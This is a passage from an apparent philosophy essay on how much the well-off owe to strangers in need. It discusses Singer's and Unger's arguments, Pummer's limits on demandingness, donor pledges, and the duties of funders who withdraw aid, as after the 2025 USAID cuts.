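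An engineer who earns $90,000 a year might give away 5 per cent of it, which Koplin and colleagues report as roughly Singer's later target for the financially comfortable. Her $4,500 a year would buy about 750 nets at GiveWell's estimate of $6 for each additional net. Most of these would go to people who would have survived anyway, but on average each year's nets would prevent about one death. Over a forty-year career she would give $180,000 and save about 44 lives on GiveWell's best guess, or 15 if each costs $12,000, without ever knowing whose lives she had saved.

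But once she has sent this year's $4,500, Singer's argument applies equally to the next $4,500. This is the demandingness objection, and the cost estimate strengthens it, because far more children are at risk than she could ever pay to protect.

### How much a person may keep

In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger argued that people excuse themselves from giving for reasons that don't matter. In one of his cases, the driver of a restored vintage car meets a man on a country road with a badly injured leg. Taking him to hospital would save the leg but ruin the leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to repair. The driver leaves him. In another case, someone receives a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, which would save more than thirty children, and throws it away. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person who ignored the letter, although donating would have cost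 much less and done much more good.

Unger's comparison does not depend on his price of about $3 a child, which was far lower than GiveWell's current estimate. The driver's repairs cost about as much as saving a life with mosquito nets does now. If the driver must spend $5,000 to save a stranger's leg, it is hard to explain why somebody at home may keep $5,000 that would save a stranger's life. One could answer that the man on the road depends on this particular driver, a kind of vulnerability that Miller thinks usually comes with being close. But the child in Congo may still die, even without depending on anyone in particular.

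Unger also devised the case of the man who must let a train destroy his sports car to save a child, and used it to argue that morality can demand most of a person's savings. Rulli and Millum suggest that a society could compensate the owner, as it pays firefighters, so that he would not bear the whole loss alone. Even without compensation, he is unlikely to face such a choice twice, while a donor faces one every month.

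Theron Pummer limits these demands more precisely. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Rules of Rescue*, he distinguishes *requiring* reasons, which help make an act obligatory, from *permitting* reasons, which help make it permissible without making it obligatory. If a woman would lose her arm by saving a stranger, that loss gives her a permitting reason not to intervene. She may still save the stranger, and it would not be wrong of her to sacrifice the arm.

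Pummer also thinks the sacrifices people make over a lifetime strengthen their permission to refuse another one. Koplin and colleagues imagine someone who has saved a toddler from the same pond on each of the last nine days, and they think this person must save the tenth. Pummer can agree, since ten short wades are a small sacrifice in total. He can still say that a woman who has given away half her income for thirty years may stop. This seems better than a rule that ignores past sacrifices or one that excuses people after a single good deed.

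A person who is free not to help may still be required to help effectively if she does help. Nobody has to run into a burning building, but someone who does, and could carry out two children as easily as one, would be wrong to leave the second behind. Pummer applies this to charity. If a donor is going to give $8,200 anyway and has no tie to either of two charities, she would be wrong to choose the one that saves one life over the one that saves two. But she might be permitted to give the money to the hospice that nursed her father, because she has a tie to it.

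They matter in Mali as well. If the flight and the operation cost $60,000, the same money spent on nets might save about fifteen people. The researchers need some special reason to spend it on one woman, and partial entrustment could be one. The dentist in Lyon has no such reason, so if he gives $60,000, he should probably spend it on nets.

### Three people with money

In the case for giving so far, rich people are ordinary people who happen to be able to help. To see whether any of them has a duty more like a gatekeeper's, it helps to compare an heiress with $500 million who has promised nobody anything, an accountant who has publicly pledged a tenth of his income, and the head of a foundation that pays for most of a rural clinic.

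Unlike the heiress, the accountant has pledged to give. Public pledges have become common among donors. Ordinary earners can sign the 10% Pledge, and the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The accountant's pledge specifies how much he must give, which Singer's principle leaves uncertain, and it may commit him to more than the general duty requires. But it does not name the people he will help. If he buys a boat instead, he has broken his word, but he had not promised a net to any particular child in Congo. His duty resembles that of the relief worker with too few blankets, who has to hand them out but does not owe one to any particular person. The foundation has made a more definite commitment if it has signed an agreement to pay the clinic's nurses until 2029.

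Nobody has made plans that rely on the heiress, but people may come to rely on a large pledge. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced plans to give $300 million over three years to programmes that GiveWell recommended. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* counted $100 million of this as funds raised in each year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion, and GiveWell has been hiring researchers and planning at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants for 2027–2032. If the money did not arrive, GiveWell would have a complaint that it could not make against the heiress. The clinic's patients would have a stronger one, because they may have stopped looking for other care.

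Private donors usually aren't assigned responsibility for particular people or problems. A tax office tells people what they owe and to whom, but no institution has made the heiress responsible for a share of the world's work against malaria. But donors can divide tasks by agreement. In Congo, GiveWell expects the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to cover most of the cost of distributing bed nets and to manage distribution in around 18 provinces, while the Against Malaria Foundation manages the rest. Once they have agreed on this division, a child in one of the Against Malaria Foundation's provinces depends on it in particular, and it has a duty to that child. The head of the clinic's foundation has the same kind of duty if other donors have stayed away from the district because she is there.

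All three have the capacity to help, and the heiress has the most. If her fortune earns 4 per cent a year, she could spend $20 million annually without reducing the capital, enough to save about 4,900 lives at GiveWell's figure of $4,100 each. But capacity alone did not explain why a GP must keep his emergency bag stocked when a skilled carpenter need not, and wealth does not give the heiress a professional role. A doctor may also be the only person who can stop a seizure in time, whereas anyone with $4,100 can buy the same nets.

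Some companies, unlike most donors, can give help that nobody else can. Thomas Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?*, argued that such firms must devote substantial resources to the victims, and applied this to drug companies and AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa. Under his rule, a firm that is not in serious financial trouble should spend at least the largest of four amounts: its social spending last year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. A company whose four figures were $20 million, $24 million, $30 million and $15 million would owe at least $30 million.

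Dunfee's minimum has the same weakness as Fletcher's appeal to medical custom. If every company in an industry gives almost nothing, each one owes almost nothing, however many people it could save. Dunfee's argument about unique competence is more convincing, especially when the company holds a patent. The patent bars other manufacturers from copying the drug, so the company is partly responsible for being the only possible rescuer. This reasoning does not apply to an heiress, because her wealth does not stop anyone else from buying nets.

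The company may also have a duty of reciprocity, because it profits from a patent monopoly that governments enforce. Rich people similarly owe something because courts and police protect their property, but it isn't obvious that they owe it to children in Congo. Schaefer (2025), in *USAID cuts*, argues that colonialism and exploitation helped make rich countries rich, which gives their governments duties of reciprocity and remediation. Remediation means making up for a wrong, and it can be more demanding than rescue. If the heiress's grandfather made his fortune from a mine that poisoned a river, she may owe the villagers downstream a great deal, even if her money could save more lives elsewhere. An equally rich novelist would not share that duty, because it would come from the harm her grandfather did.

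The heiress therefore has a general duty, which may be very large, but nothing much like a role. The accountant has a special obligation that he created himself. The foundation's head is most like the gatekeeper, because people depend on her foundation to keep doing a particular task.

### When a funder leaves

Schaefer describes what can happen when a funder suddenly stops its support. In early February 2025 Babagana Bukar Mohammed, a seven-year-old Nigerian boy with sickle cell disease, developed a fever. His mother took him to a nearby clinic, but it had closed because USAID, the US aid agency that funded it, had ordered it to stop work. His condition was treatable, but he died that night.

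On McMahan's account, a funder who stops paying withdraws its own aid and lets patients die. That description fits a funder who leaves things as they were before it came, but it fits less well when the funder's presence has kept other helpers away. *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* examines two Ugandan districts that lost support from PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, between 2015 and 2017. A health ministry official thought that the government had not replaced the money because it expected PEPFAR to come back. PEPFAR returned in 2020, but until then patients had to manage without help from PEPFAR or the government.

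GiveWell worries about a similar effect in Congo, where its grant will provide about two thirds of the funding for net campaigns. It expected the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on buying and delivering nets without the grant, but the Global Fund can now spend that sum on delivery alone. If the grant fell through at the last moment, Congo could have the transport and storage for a campaign but hardly any nets. Families would go without nets they would have received if GiveWell had never got involved. "We only stopped giving" would be a poor defence, because GiveWell would have made matters worse.

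Ghimire (2026), in *Not Every Country Can Absorb a Shock*, proposes rules for how funders should withdraw when essential services depend on them. A funder should maintain a minimum level of care for a grace period, usually 12 to 18 months. It should also publish a list of protected services, such as vaccination and care in pregnancy, and agree on a joint plan for who will take over each task. Ghimire reports that many Nepali health facilities went months without contraceptive injections and implants after American aid stopped. In Afghanistan, 167 health facilities had shut by early March 2025, leaving about 1.6 million people without access to care.

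These rules fit the head of the foundation well. A railway may stop employing a watchman if it warns the people who rely on him, and a foundation should likewise be free to leave if it gives others time to replace it. The time needed depends on how easily they can do so. A city hospital with several donors may need only a few months, whereas a district with one clinic and a poor government may need longer than Ghimire's 18 months.

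Organisations between the donor and the recipients have duties too, even if they did not choose to stop the aid. Eckenwiler, Munoz-Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking through abrupt closure in humanitarian assistance*, describe a Filipino charity that lost its USAID money while preparing villages for floods. It still had 1,467 emergency bags that it had meant to hand out at an evacuation drill. The charity could not continue the project, but it made the closure less harmful by meeting with local partners to explain what it knew, finding money to cover half its staff's salaries for a month, and giving the villages' finished flood plans to local government.

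If leaving is so burdensome, donors might decide never to start, just as Lord Lowry feared that doctors might never try a treatment. But a donor can limit the duty by announcing an end date before anyone comes to depend on the money. The patients then know what to expect, and the government knows when it will have to pay.

### Whether private donors had to replace government aid

The cuts of 2025 also raised the question of whether donors who had never funded the closed clinics should step in. Most foundation leaders and analysts said that foundations could not fill the gap. *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows*, from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, puts American cuts to the main foreign aid accounts at around $8.3 billion and American foundations' spending on development in the late 2010s at about $6 billion a year. A CGD project raised more than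 $100 million for over 80 urgent projects, and GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in response to the cuts.

Lindborg, Laugharn and Gopal (2026), in *Philanthropy's role in a changing development landscape*, go further and argue that philanthropy should invest in ideas and institutions for the future instead of trying to fill the gap. The Population Institute takes the opposite view on family planning in *Philanthropy's changing role one year after the fall of USAID*. It calculates that Americans could replace the lost American funding by giving one extra cent for every $10 they already give to charity.

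Foundations cannot replace all the aid, but that does not excuse them from replacing some. A swimmer who can't save everyone from a sinking ferry should still save the people she can reach, and CGD agrees that foundations should directly save some of the lives at risk. The Population Institute's figure shows that one part of the gap would be cheap to fill. But a hundred causes could each have the same claim to an extra cent in every ten dollars, and meeting all those claims would take an extra dollar in every ten.

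The better reason for restraint is that governments may never resume their aid if private donors take over. In Uganda, the expectation that PEPFAR would return seems to have had this effect on another government. However, a donor who lets a clinic close to pressure Congress is using the clinic's patients to make a political point. It would be better to keep the clinic open and say publicly, as CGD recommends, that private money can't replace government money.

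The clinic's patients were not relying on any of these donors, so none of them had the duty to the patients that USAID had. The donors had only the general duty to help, and perhaps a duty to give whatever they had pledged. Schaefer therefore places the main responsibility on governments. The United Nations target for aid from rich countries is 0.7 per cent of national income. He notes that the United States gave 0.22 per cent in 2024, before the cuts, when the average for wealthy countries was 0.33 per cent.

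### Fairness and power

This gives private donors a complaint about fairness, because each would owe little if governments and other rich people did their part. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people need not sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Ten million comfortable people could have paid for GiveWell's grant to Congo by giving $27.60 each, so on this view the engineer might send $27.60 towards the nets and stop.

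The engineer's complaint against the people who did not pay is justified, but the children who will die without nets have done nothing unfair. Miller's view that justice requires a bystander to do only his own share seemed hard to accept when the lifeguard refused to leave his lunch, and it is no easier to accept here. Fairness helps to explain why the engineer may stop sooner than Singer's stricter principle allows. Other people's refusal can increase how much she has to give, but giving need not take over her life.

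A different objection concerns the power that giving brings. Devex's *As aid dwindles, can philanthropy rewrite the rules of giving?* reports the criticism that philanthropists have often shaped projects around their own interests rather than what communities need. CGD's *What Does Philanthropy's Global Footprint Tell Us About Its Role* also warns against treating foundations as a substitute for "predictable, publicly accountable" finance. Voters can't remove the heiress for a bad decision, as they can a health minister who closes the wrong clinic.

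Government donors can misuse this power too. In Johannesburg, clinics for sex workers expanded with American HIV money, according to *Demanding solidarity, not salvation*. But a 2003 American law required organisations taking the money to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, so the clinics had to condemn their own patients' work. American voters could in principle have changed the law, but the patients could not vote in American elections.

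The objection is a good reason for donors to change how they give, rather than to give nothing. GiveWell, for instance, will pay for a second round of nets in five Congolese provinces only if the national malaria programme and other partners agree. A donor could also publish its reasons, let patients help choose its priorities, or give money directly to poor families to spend as they like. The more a district depends on one funder, the more that funder owes residents an explanation of its decisions and a say in them.

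It would be risky, though, to say that the heiress holds an office simply because she is rich. A gatekeeper has authority over the gate because the railway gave it to him, and the railway can take it away. No one appointed her to look after Congo's children, so her duty to help gives her no right to decide how their health service should work. Critics of philanthropy may reasonably prefer to tax her and let elected governments spend the money. That might well be fairer, but the lack of such a tax doesn't justify her keeping the $20 million.
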